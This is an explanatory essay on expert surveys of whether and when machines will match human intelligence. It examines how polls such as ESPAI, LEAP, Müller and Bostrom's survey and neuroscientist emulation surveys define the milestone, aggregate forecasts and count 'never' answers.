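# Do experts think computers will match human intelligence, and how much should their agreement count?

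## What the claim says and how expert opinion is measured

People often say that most neuroscientists and AI researchers expect computers to become as intelligent as humans eventually. Matching human intelligence here means doing the full range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people do. The researchers who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which gave artificial intelligence its name, conjectured that someone could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Philosophers have debated the idea, and several groups now poll experts on whether and when machines will match people. The largest poll surveyed thousands of experts.

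### Possible, ever, when

The everyday claim combines three questions. Could a machine match human intelligence in principle, or does the human mind have something no machine can have? Will anyone ever build such a machine? If so, when?

Someone can answer, without contradiction, that a machine with human intelligence is possible but will never be built. For example, an engineer may regard the brain as a physical mechanism and see no reason why a machine could not do everything it does. She may still expect that nobody will ever build one, because it would cost more than the people it replaced, because governments will ban the work after a bad accident, or because a war will destroy the laboratories and chip factories first.

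Anything that someone will build must be possible, so a person who thinks the machine is impossible has answered all three questions. A person who thinks it is possible still has to decide whether and when someone will build it. Dates get most of the attention, but a researcher who moves her guess from 2060 to 2045 has not changed her mind about whether machines will match human intelligence.

Pollsters do not always keep the questions apart. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, and according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, 22.3% of them chose the answer that human-level AI already exists, others chose a range of years, and 3.9% chose the answer that nobody can achieve it. "Cannot be achieved" is a reply about possibility and a range of years is a reply about timing. None of the options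 in the report fits the engineer. (With 103 respondents the percentages carry little weight anyway.)

### Four definitions

The word "intelligent" is too vague for a questionnaire, so survey designers ask about the work machines can do instead. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran among authors at leading AI venues in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption, to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to set aside tasks for which being human is itself the qualification, such as sitting on a jury.

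Under those instructions, the engineer's objection about war no longer applies, because respondents had to assume there would be no war. A ban on using the machines doesn't matter either, because they only have to be feasible. It is less clear whether a ban on research would count as a disruption. Only the cost objection still applies in full. A forecast for HLMI therefore falls somewhere between an answer to "possible" and an answer to "ever", and a respondent who fears that civilisation will collapse first cannot express that fear.

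Grace and colleagues asked a different set of respondents about a second version, full automation of labour (FAOL). This is the point at which, for every occupation, someone could build machines that do the job better and more cheaply than human workers. Grace and colleagues point out that, since occupations consist of tasks, achieving HLMI seems to mean that FAOL has been achieved too, or is at least close. Respondents nonetheless date FAOL decades later than HLMI, and nobody knows exactly why.

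Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the more popular and looser term for AI at human level across many fields. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls the term "frustratingly nebulous", and definitions collected by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, vary widely. One from 1997, written with international security in mind, requires systems that rival the brain in complexity and speed and could serve in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind proposed five levels of AGI in 2023. A system reaches the lowest level by matching an unskilled person at non-physical tasks, and the highest by outperforming every skilled person at them. The same system could be AGI at DeepMind's lowest level and far from it under OpenAI's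 charter, so a percentage for "AGI" is useless without a definition.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of experts, successful forecasters and the public, uses a much tighter version of the claim. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional, at 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The panelists forecast AGI indirectly, by estimating the chance that more than half of LEAP's own panelists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists.

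Unlike the other terms, the fourth, whole brain emulation, names a method. An emulation is a digital copy of a particular brain that reproduces its causal structure closely enough to behave as the original would. The idea comes up mainly in arguments about what is possible in principle.

HLMI covers physical as well as office work and must cost less than human labour, so on any natural reading it meets LEAP's requirements for ability and cost. It might not meet LEAP's requirement that a product be on sale. LEAP's AGI is a much lower bar than HLMI, since a system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers would qualify even if it could not wire a house. HLMI implies that machines have matched human intelligence, because its tasks include intellectual ones. But a machine that matched people at every intellectual task would meet neither survey's definition if it cost a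 thousand times their wages.

Emulation would also count as matching human intelligence, at least once someone had copied enough people, because a copied chemist could do the chemist's thinking. It would count as HLMI only if the copies ran cheaply and had machines to act through. Running them could be expensive. In 2005, simulating one second of activity in a network with as many neurons as a human brain took 27 processors 50 days, and that network was generic, not a copy of a particular person's brain. Engineers could meet the other three definitions without emulation, using systems that look nothing like a brain.

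### Intelligence and consciousness

All four definitions concern what a machine does. Whether it has conscious experience is a separate question, and many experts answer the two questions differently. For example, a researcher can expect machines to do every job in a hospital but doubt that any of them will ever feel pain or boredom.

The philosopher John Searle distinguished "weak AI", the position that a machine can act intelligently, from "strong AI", the position that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind in the same sense that people do. He attacked only the strong version, and held that even if a program acted exactly like a human mind, it would still be an open question whether it had mental states. Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed judging machines by their conversation, observed that people extend to each other the polite convention that everyone thinks, and he saw no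 reason to refuse it to a machine that behaved the same way.

A poll on machine consciousness cannot substitute for a poll on machine intelligence, because an expert who says computers will never "really think" may still accept a forecast of HLMI.

### From opinions to a figure

The opinion a survey represents depends on who is asked. For the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues set out to reach everyone who had published in the previous year at any of six leading AI venues. They gathered about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them, of which 1,607 failed. Of the 18,459 people with working addresses, 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. LEAP's organisers instead survey a standing panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters repeatedly, so they can see how the same people's views change.

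At a response rate of 15%, 85% of the people invited did not reply, and they may think differently from those who did. Grace, in *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, distinguishes between people who never start the survey and people who start but skip a question. Skipping was rare in 2023, when on average 96% of those who saw a question answered it. Never starting is the larger risk, and the team tried to limit it with a $50 payment, an advance notice, at least four reminders and an invitation that described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". Grace cites an analysis that puts the expected response rate at around 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The latest round, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had a response rate of about 10%. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives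 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after the team removed people it had invited by mistake.

A single figure is often based on fewer people than took the survey. To keep the questionnaire short, Grace and colleagues gave most questions to a random fraction of respondents. In 2023 they had 1,714 usable answers on HLMI and 774 on FAOL. Because the assignment was random, each group is a fair sample of everyone who replied.

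Most published results are medians. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are ordered from earliest to latest. If five experts answer 2035, 2040, 2050, 2090 and "never", the median is 2050. These answers have no average, because "never" is not a number. But the median doesn't show how many experts answered "never", which matters a good deal when the question is whether machines will ever match human intelligence. If the expert who answered 2090 had said "never" instead, the median would still be 2050, even though two of the five experts would then think it will never happen.

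A single year also doesn't show how sure a person is, so half of ESPAI respondents give three. These are the numbers of years within which they think HLMI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. The other half are given fixed dates and supply the probabilities. Someone who answers 5, 20 and 60 years thinks HLMI is unlikely but possible within five years and as likely as not within twenty, and leaves a 10% chance that it takes more than sixty years or never arrives. The 90% year is the closest this format comes to asking whether HLMI will ever arrive. A respondent who thinks there is an 85% chance that it ever will has no 90% year to give, and can only write "never".

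Grace and colleagues then combine the answers into one forecast. They fit a smooth curve to each person's three points to show how the probability rises over time, then average the curves. The headline date is the year when the average reaches 50%, which is not the same as the median respondent's date. In an invented example, three people put their 50% year at 10 years from now, 20 years from now, and never. The median is 20 years. If the first person's probability has risen to 80% by then and the third's is still 0%, the average at year 20 is (80 + 50 + 0) / 3, or about 43%. If the first two probabilities rise to 90% and 65% by year 30, the average reaches about 52%, so the headline date is close to 30 years.

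The method is better suited to estimating when HLMI will arrive than whether it ever will. The curves are gamma distributions, a standard statistical shape that always rises toward 100% over time. They cannot represent a person who sees a 20% chance that HLMI never arrives; they can only spread the rise over an enormous span. Where respondents wrote "never", the team entered 100 million years. Grace and colleagues found that the exact number made little difference to their analysis, which is reassuring about the headline date, but that date does not measure how many researchers think HLMI will ever arrive.

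The Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panelists two separate questions: how likely AGI is before 2100, and in which year it would arrive if it does come by then. In spring 2026, the median answers were 80% and 2050. Someone who held both views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 40%, half of the 80%. Quoting 2050 as the year by which experts expect AGI therefore leaves out the condition that it arrives before 2100. The 20% chance that it doesn't includes both the possibility that AGI arrives later and the possibility that it never arrives.

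### What each profession knows

AI researchers build the systems, so they know what current methods can do and where they fail. Many have also seen progress in their own specialty speed up or stall over their careers. Neuroscientists study the brain, which already has the ability in question, so they are the people to ask which of its functions a machine would have to reproduce and how much about those functions remains unexplained. The two groups' knowledge overlaps less than outsiders may suppose. A neuroscientist who spends twenty years studying the visual cortex of mice gains no special knowledge of chip prices or training methods from that work, and a specialist in training neural networks may know little about real neurons.

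Both bodies of knowledge bear on whether a machine could match human intelligence in principle, though philosophers would add that part of that question belongs to their field. Whether and when a machine will do so also depends on money, law, politics and luck. Neither profession trains its members to predict those, or to make long-range forecasts of any kind. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents "are experts in AI research, not AI forecasting". Only 7.6% of them reported having given a great deal of thought to when something like HLMI would arrive. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) adds that no expert can have a track record of predicting AGI, which makes it hard to check whether their 50% estimates are well calibrated.

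LEAP's organisers include superforecasters partly for contrast with the specialists. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) uses the term only for people who finished a year in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency, or who did very well on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. They have the forecasting record that the two professions lack, but they earned it on geopolitical questions, not on what machines will be able to do by the end of the century.

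## What AI researchers expect

Pollsters have asked AI researchers about human-level machines since at least 1972, usually to find out when to expect them. Few have reported how many answered "never". In the polls that include this figure, the share ranges from about 1% to 41%, and much of that spread seems to come from differences in the question.

### The early polls

In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or close to machine intelligence how many years it would take for computers to show intelligence at adult human level. He published the answers in 1973. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) lists the five points on his graph: nobody chose 5 years, 1% chose 10, 17% chose 20, 19% chose 50 and 25% chose more than 50. These add up to 62%. The figures may be head counts instead of percentages,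 though this is a guess. They would then cover 62 of the 67 people, and about 40% of those 62 would have answered "more than 50 years". The graph has no point for "never", so it doesn't show how many of the 67 thought computers would never reach that level.

The next poll, which did offer "never" as an answer, took place in 2006 at AI@50, a conference at Dartmouth College marking fifty years since the original workshop there. Using wireless voting devices, the organisers polled the audience on the earliest date at which machines would "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 votes, 50 (41%) were for "never", another 50 were for "more than 50 years", and the remaining 23 were for dates within fifty years.

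It isn't clear whose opinion this was. AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* reports that Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed AI forecasts in 2013, thought many of the voters were probably college students and some may have taken the question to be partly about consciousness. Müller, who attended, recalls that those present included many prominent researchers, among them every living participant of the 1956 workshop, as well as graduate students on US defence research funding and a few theoreticians. The published counts do not separate the votes of prominent researchers from those of students.

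The other votes that day lend some support to the idea that people had consciousness in mind. When the organisers asked when we would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, 21% of 89 voters said never. On a similar question about the brain's architecture, 14% of 110 said never. "Never" got many more votes on the main question, about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, than on either question about the brain. Anyone who answered "never" to the main question but gave a date for understanding the brain must have been thinking of some obstacle other than ignorance of the brain, and an obvious candidate is the belief that a simulation of thought would still lack experience. The comparison is loose, because a different number of people voted on each question. Even if the "never" votes are taken at face value, 59% of the votes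 on the main question were for some date.

Two small conference polls followed. Baum and two colleagues questioned 21 participants at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), who gave their names with their answers. They put a 50% chance on a machine passing a third-grade school exam by 2030, the Turing test by 2040 and Nobel-level research by 2045. Sandberg and Bostrom polled 35 people anonymously at a 2011 conference in Oxford and got a median of 2050 for human-level machine intelligence, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. People who attend a conference on building AGI are a poor sample for measuring doubt that it is possible, and Müller and Bostrom's summary of the two polls doesn't report how many respondents answered "never".

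### Müller and Bostrom's count of "never"

For their own survey, Müller and Bostrom wrote to about 550 people in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 replies, a response rate of 31%. They chose four groups:

- participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, where Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of the field, had been a keynote speaker (43 replies)
- participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI (72 replies)
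- members of the Greek association for AI (26 replies)
- the 100 most cited living authors in AI (29 replies).

They also used the term "high-level machine intelligence", but defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". This is easier to achieve than ESPAI's version because the machine does not have to be cheaper than a person or better at everything. Respondents had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. They then gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of such a machine existing. For each, they could pick a year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never".

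The median estimate for when computers would have a 10% chance of matching human intelligence was 2022. The median was 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Two people (1.2%) answered "never" for the 10% chance, seven (4.1%) for the 50% chance and 28 (16.5%) for the 90% chance.

These three counts measure different degrees of doubt. A respondent who ticks "never" at 10% thinks there is less than one chance in ten that such a machine will ever exist. One who ticks "never" at 50% thinks it will probably never exist. "Never" at 90% is a much milder answer, since it includes people who think the machine will probably exist. So about one respondent in 25 thought such a machine would probably never exist, while about one in six was less than 90% confident that it would.

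Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their medians, which hardly affects the 50% date but does affect the 90% date. The 90% median, 2075, includes only the people who thought the probability would reach 90% at all. The 28 others should be counted as later than any date given, which would make the median later.

An obvious objection to this survey is that 72 of the 170 replies came from participants in the AGI conferences, who, as Müller and Bostrom acknowledge, are committed to pursuing general AI. The paper does not break down the "never" answers by group, but if all of them came from the other 98 respondents, they would make up 7% of that group's answers at the 50% level (seven replies) and 29% at the 90% level (28 replies). Even on that worst-case assumption, more than nine in ten of those respondents thought that high-level machine intelligence was at least as likely as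 not to arrive eventually. The groups also differed little on dates. The median year for a 50% chance was 2040 among the AGI participants, 2048 among the philosophy conference participants, and 2050 among both the Greek association's members and the most cited authors.

When asked earlier which research approaches might contribute most to such a machine, 17.8% of respondents, about 30 people, ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim". Only seven of the 170 then said that the machine would probably never exist. More than twenty people therefore said that no method would help to build the machine, yet gave a year by which it was as likely as not to exist. Some may have clicked carelessly, or read the option as "no single method". The share of sceptics in the same survey could be 1% or 18%, depending on which answer one counts.

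### The ESPAI series

The four ESPAI rounds are much larger and use the stricter definition of HLMI. Almost all the questions in the 2023 round were identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), so the forecast dates are comparable.

| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI by | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
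| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, its page for the latest round, and the first three dates come from Grace and colleagues. The 2042 date comes from Portfolio's (2026) account of the latest round, which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 round. The difference is probably due to rounding, since Grace and colleagues give 2060 but also describe the 2022 forecast as 37 years away, which would make it 2059.

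The date moved by one year between 2016 and 2022. It then jumped thirteen years between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, and another five by December 2024. The 2022 survey went to researchers who had published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and the 2023 survey to those who had published at six venues. The wider sample doesn't account for the jump, since Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the four new venues had much the same opinions as those from the original two.

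Forecasts for narrower achievements moved far less. Grace and colleagues asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, such as folding laundry or translating speech, and the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of success came forward by one year on average. Respondents already expected many of these tasks within a few years, so those dates could not come forward by much. Of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, 15 had later expected dates in 2023 than in 2016, and three had earlier ones.

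Grace and colleagues also estimated a date indirectly, by asking respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, then projecting that pace forward. In 2023 the median projection was 19 years to human-level performance in the area, compared with 24 years when they asked about HLMI directly. The answers suggest that the HLMI date roughly fits what researchers say about their own work, although the two questions differ because one area can reach human level while others lag.

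Estimates have not moved steadily earlier since Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012–13, although *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a consistent shift in that direction. The dates it lists go from about mid-century in that survey to 2061 in 2016, then back to 2047. The most likely explanation for the later date in 2016 is that ESPAI set a higher bar and asked different people. The shift towards earlier dates occurred within the ESPAI series, nearly all of it since 2022.

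The headline ESPAI results do not include the number of respondents who chose "never", but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 round, gives an indirect clue. Even for full automation of labour, the later of the two milestones, the median answer for a 90% chance was 200 years away. The typical respondent was therefore willing to name a date by which full automation would be very likely.

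### LEAP's forecast for this century

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI does not require respondents to state directly how likely high-level machine intelligence is ever to arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel a closer question in the panel's eighth survey wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists.

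This is technically a forecast of how a panel will vote. Even if a company releases a system in 2060 that meets the definition, the forecast comes true only if most of the panel agrees that it does. The definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a stubborn panelist could always point to one where the system seems to fall short. The panel could also wrongly declare AGI because of an impressive product that fails in some occupation nobody checked. Few of today's panelists will still be forecasting in the 2090s, so predicting the vote at the end of the century also requires guessing how future panelists, who may not be born yet, would judge.

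The vote is probably still a fair measure of whether AGI has arrived. If a product anyone could buy outperformed nearly all lawyers, accountants and programmers for years, a panel of AI experts would almost certainly notice. Most of the error would be in timing. The panel might take several years to agree, which matters for a forecast about 2030 but very little for one about the whole century. A panelist who is confident that AGI will arrive but less confident that her colleagues will recognize it should give a somewhat lower probability than she assigns to AGI itself.

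The experts' median estimate of the probability of AGI before 2100 was 80%, so at least half of them answered 80% or higher. Most of them therefore think AGI is more likely than not by then, though this doesn't mean that 80% of experts expect it.

On the condition that AGI does come before 2100, the experts' median answers put a 25% chance on 2039 or earlier, 50% on 2050 and 75% on 2065. Multiplying by 80% removes the condition, at least roughly, since the medians may belong to different people:

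- 20% by 2039
- 40% by 2050
- 60% by 2065
- 80% by 2100.

Someone who held exactly these views would expect AGI, if it arrives this century, to arrive fairly soon, probably by 2065. She gives the 35 years after 2065 a 20% probability, the same as the period up to 2039. The remaining 20% covers AGI arriving after 2100 or never. If 2065 passed without AGI, and she had learned nothing else in the meantime, these two possibilities would be equally likely, so her probability of AGI by 2100 would have fallen from 80% to 50%.

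The 20% that the median expert withholds covers more than doubt about whether AGI is possible. As the institute describes its question, LEAP's panelists are not told, as ESPAI's respondents are, to assume undisturbed science and ignore adoption. A panelist who is certain that AGI is possible can therefore still answer 80%, because a war or a permanent ban might prevent it or a necessary breakthrough might not come until 2130. Nobody can tell from the answer how much of the 20% is doubt about possibility.

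The superforecasters' median was also 80%, with 2047 as the conditional date. They are not AI researchers, so people who work on the technology aren't the only ones who give that figure.

### Doubts about current methods

Many AI researchers doubt that the industry's current approach will succeed, and journalists sometimes present this as doubt that the goal can be reached. The best-known figure comes from a 2025 panel report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. According to Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, 76% of the 475 researchers who answered the panel's survey thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI). Scaling up means making the models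 bigger and training them with more data and computing power.

The 76% were answering a question about one particular route to human-level intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who helped to organise the report, told Live Science that he has doubts about current methods because they all train large feedforward circuits, networks in which information passes in one direction from input to output. He thinks such circuits represent concepts poorly. They have to grow enormous to capture a concept even approximately, more or less as a glorified lookup table, so they need vast amounts of data and still leave gaps. His example is that ordinary human players can beat Go programs that are supposedly superhuman. His argument concerns only one kind of design, so someone who accepts it can still expect a different design to work. Live Science also reports that the experts saw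 more potential in probabilistic programming, in which developers write programs that reason explicitly about uncertainty.

The survey also reflects views from early 2025. Some respondents cited the absence of GPT-5, OpenAI's rumoured next model, as a sign of stagnation, but OpenAI released it that August. It is unclear whether the 76% would be as high today.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has said repeatedly that machines will eventually surpass people in every domain. This places him with the majority on whether machines will ever match human intelligence, although newspapers tend to quote him as a sceptic. His scepticism is about large language models. He has argued for years that they will not lead to human-level intelligence, because predicting text does not teach a system how the physical world behaves. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine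 Intelligence* (2022), he proposed an alternative in which a machine learns an internal model of the world and uses it to plan its actions.

The Cybernews poll of October 2026 asked the same people both questions. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. According to Playtech, 52.4% of the 103 researchers said that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 26.2% said that current methods might be enough, and 19.4% said that they are enough. Only 3.9% said that AGI cannot be achieved. That is about 54 people who said a breakthrough was needed and four who said AGI was impossible, so at least 50 of the 54 thought that current methods fall short but did not rule out AGI.

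There is no reason to believe that the 103 respondents to a media outlet's online poll were a random sample. Even if they were, four "cannot be achieved" answers would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 1.5% to nearly 10%. The 22.3% who said that AGI already exists were answering under a looser definition than LEAP's.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025, on a related question, whether AI systems could take over the work of improving AI. Here too, the interviewees agreed about possibility but not timing. They thought AI could come to improve itself recursively, with each version helping to build a better one, but disagreed about when. Those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the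 leading companies. The interviews are only indirect evidence on human-level intelligence, because a system could conceivably automate AI research and remain poor at other things.

### What the dates imply about "ever"

A forecast of when HLMI will arrive also sets a minimum for the probability that it ever will, because the chance of it arriving by 2042 can't exceed the chance of it arriving at all. If the average forecast in the latest ESPAI round reaches 50% in 2042, then the same respondents' average probability that HLMI will ever arrive, assuming science continues undisturbed, is at least 50%. It is higher if they see any chance of HLMI first arriving after 2042, as they clearly do.

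Forecasts for later dates give a higher minimum for the chance that computers ever match human intelligence. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends summarising the ESPAI answers with two points instead of one: a 20% chance by 2048 that it will be feasible to automate all tasks or occupations, and an 80% chance by 2103. The second figure depends partly on the fitted curves, which climb towards 100% whatever the respondents believe. LEAP's panelists stated their 80% directly, so it does not depend on a fitted curve. It is also a minimum for the chance of ever, but only for a system that does not have to do physical work, and subject to the panel recognising it.

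The shift from 2061 to 2042 adds little to this, because researchers who had always been certain that HLMI would come could have produced the same shift just by expecting it sooner.

The direct counts of "never" are therefore more useful here than the headline dates, even though they come from much smaller polls. Müller and Bostrom found that 4.1% thought high-level machine intelligence would probably never exist, and Cybernews found that 3.9% thought AGI could not be achieved. The close match is an accident, since the definitions differ and the figures represent only seven and four people respectively. But both polls were about what machines would be able to do, and in both only a few percent firmly disbelieved. The 41% at AI@50 answered a question about "every other aspect of human intelligence", which a reasonable person could take to include having feelings. The two later polls are a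 better guide to whether experts think machines will match people at intellectual tasks.

Few AI researchers firmly reject the idea that computers will match human intelligence, but perhaps few are nearly certain of it either. One in six of Müller and Bostrom's respondents would not give it a 90% chance even over thousands of years, and half of LEAP's experts put the chance of it happening by the end of this century at 80% or less. It is fair to say that most AI researchers expect it, but too strong to say they agree that it will happen.

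In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, a survey of more than 4,000 researchers, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) complain that polls asking for predictions of a technological threshold "mask the uncertainty and diversity that normally characterises scientific research". The complaint is fair when the question is whether the threshold will ever be reached. The four ESPAI rounds collected more than 5,000 sets of answers, and many respondents could write "never" at the 10%, 50% and 90% probability levels. Publishing the number who did so would reveal more about whether AI researchers expect machines to match human intelligence than revising the median year again.

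## What neuroscientists expect

No large survey seems to have asked neuroscientists directly whether machines will match human intelligence. The neuroscientist Christof Koch (2019), in *Proust among the Machines*, wrote that most experts accept that computers will achieve AGI "sooner or later", but he gave no source. Navarro-Peña, Arrondo and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent philosophical commitments in neuroscience*, polled 2,657 neuroscientists about the mind and the brain. They asked nothing about AI but encouraged other researchers to ask about it.

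The evidence is therefore indirect. It consists mainly of that poll, a smaller survey about memory that included questions on whole brain emulation, and some collections of short interviews.

### Views on mind and brain

In April and May 2025, Navarro-Peña and colleagues emailed 280,225 people who had published in neuroscience journals during the previous ten years. Nearly a fifth of the messages bounced, and only 1.39% of the people with working addresses replied.

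Of those who answered, 63.6% agreed, fully or partly, that all human mental activity is reducible to the functioning of the brain. Someone who believes this cannot argue that machines will fall short of people because they lack a non-physical mind, since she thinks people lack one too. But she may still doubt that a computer can do what a brain does. On average, respondents rated the theory that brain function is a kind of computation 5.39 out of 10 as a framework for understanding the brain. Only 34.7% agreed that a human being is a set of functions that could run in different physical materials, and 21.9% agreed that neuroscience will achieve "mental uploading", the transfer of a person's mental activity to a synthetic device.

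The last two figures don't measure how many neuroscientists expect machines to match human intelligence, because a neuroscientist who thinks there is more to a person than a set of functions can still expect a machine to do a person's job.

The answers also need some caution because some respondents agreed with contradictory statements. While 63.6% agreed that mental activity is reducible to the brain, 42.9% agreed that it is not entirely reducible to the nervous system. These figures add up to more than 100%, so at least 6% of respondents agreed, at least partly, with both statements.

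### The survey on memory and emulation

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists how the brain stores long-term memories and whether anyone could ever copy a brain. They surveyed two groups between August and October 2024. The first group was experts on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain, and 33 of the 273 with working addresses replied (12.1%). The second was people who had presented work at COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience, and 279 of 3,830 replied (7.3%). The researchers paid the engram experts $75 and the COSYNE group $20 for completing the survey. About a quarter of the people who started did not finish.

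Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation. Biostasis means preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them later, so the foundation has an interest in whether a preserved brain retains memories. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book subtitled *How and Why We Should Abolish Death*. These interests probably didn't affect who took part, because the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, but they could have affected the choice and wording of the questions.

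A bigger concern is that nine in ten respondents came from COSYNE, which attracts people who build mathematical models of the brain. Navarro-Peña and colleagues found that computational neuroscientists were more favourable to the computational view of the brain than neuroscientists in several other areas. The respondents may therefore be more favourable to emulation than neuroscientists in general.

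Of respondents, 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in which neurons connect and how strongly, and not of molecular details inside the cells. Fewer agreed when Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked whether it would be possible in theory to read a specific memory, such as a password, from a static snapshot of a brain: 45.6% agreed and 32.1% disagreed. The median respondent gave a 41% chance that a perfectly preserved brain would retain enough information for someone to decode at least some memories. That median lies between two clusters of answers, around 10% and 75%. Engram experts gave a median of 30% and the COSYNE group 50%, but with so few experts the difference could be due to chance.

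Respondents gave two probabilities that someone could in theory create an emulation that reproduced an animal's long-term memories:

- 40% (median) with a detailed map of the animal's preserved brain, plus recordings of brain activity from other members of its species
- 62% (median) with a complete map and detailed recordings from the animal's own brain cells.

Recordings matter because a preserved brain is inactive. A map shows how its cells connect but may not show how each cell responds to a signal. The McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* interviews six researchers at MIT. One of them, Davy Deng, a doctoral student who works on digital brains, points out that scientists have the complete wiring diagram of the one-millimetre worm *C. elegans* but still cannot emulate its brain activity. He concludes that they also need the chemical signature of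 each connection and images of the whole animal's activity as it behaves. Jeffrey Brown, another student in the same laboratory, says that researchers don't agree on how much detail would be enough.

### The clash between the probabilities and the dates

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked for the years by which respondents were 10%, 50% and 90% confident that someone would have emulated at least one worm, one mouse and one human. The medians were:

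| Species | 10% confident | 50% confident | 90% confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The last row is hard to reconcile with the 40% and 62% figures, because someone who sees only a 62% chance that emulation is possible cannot consistently be 90% confident that it will happen by 2200.

The problem remains even if the medians belong to different people. At least half of the respondents gave 2200 or earlier for 90% confidence. If they all thought that an emulation had to be built from a map and recordings of the same brain, each should have put the chance that this could work at 90% or more. The median estimate of that chance would then have been about 90% instead of 62%.

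However, the 62% applies to one method, while the question about years doesn't specify any, so a respondent could be counting on another, perhaps one that nobody has thought of yet. Suppose she gives the map and recordings a 62% chance of being enough, and is certain that if they are, someone will build the emulation by 2200. To be 90% confident overall, she needs another 28 percentage points from the 38% of cases in which they are not enough. She must believe that another method would succeed in 28/38, or about 74%, of those cases. If she starts from 40%, the figure rises to 83%. This is a lot of confidence to place in unknown methods, especially in cases where a complete map and detailed recordings have turned out to be inadequate.

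The list of possible answers probably explains some of the rest. Respondents had to choose either "Never" or the nearest of eleven years, the last of which was 2200. Someone who had 2600 in mind would have chosen 2200, so for some people "2200" may have meant "eventually". But someone who gives emulation a 62% chance of being possible can't consistently be 90% confident that it will eventually happen.

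Some respondents may also have avoided "Never" because it looks like a flat denial, and chosen the last year on the list instead. As in the ESPAI surveys, "Never" can be the only consistent answer at the 90% level even for someone who thinks an emulation will probably exist one day. Some respondents also wrote that they were unsure what counted as an emulation, and they may have had something cruder in mind when they gave their dates.

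The differences between the questions could therefore explain the conflict, but only if many respondents were very confident in other methods. More likely, the 90% date overstates their confidence. The 50% date is more believable, since someone who thinks there is a 62% chance that emulation is possible can consistently give it a 50% chance of happening by 2125.

Only 10.3% of respondents gave less than a 10% chance that a human emulation will ever exist. Among Müller and Bostrom's respondents, 1.2% were as doubtful about high-level machine intelligence. Strong doubt was more common among the neuroscientists, but they were asked about a much more specific achievement.

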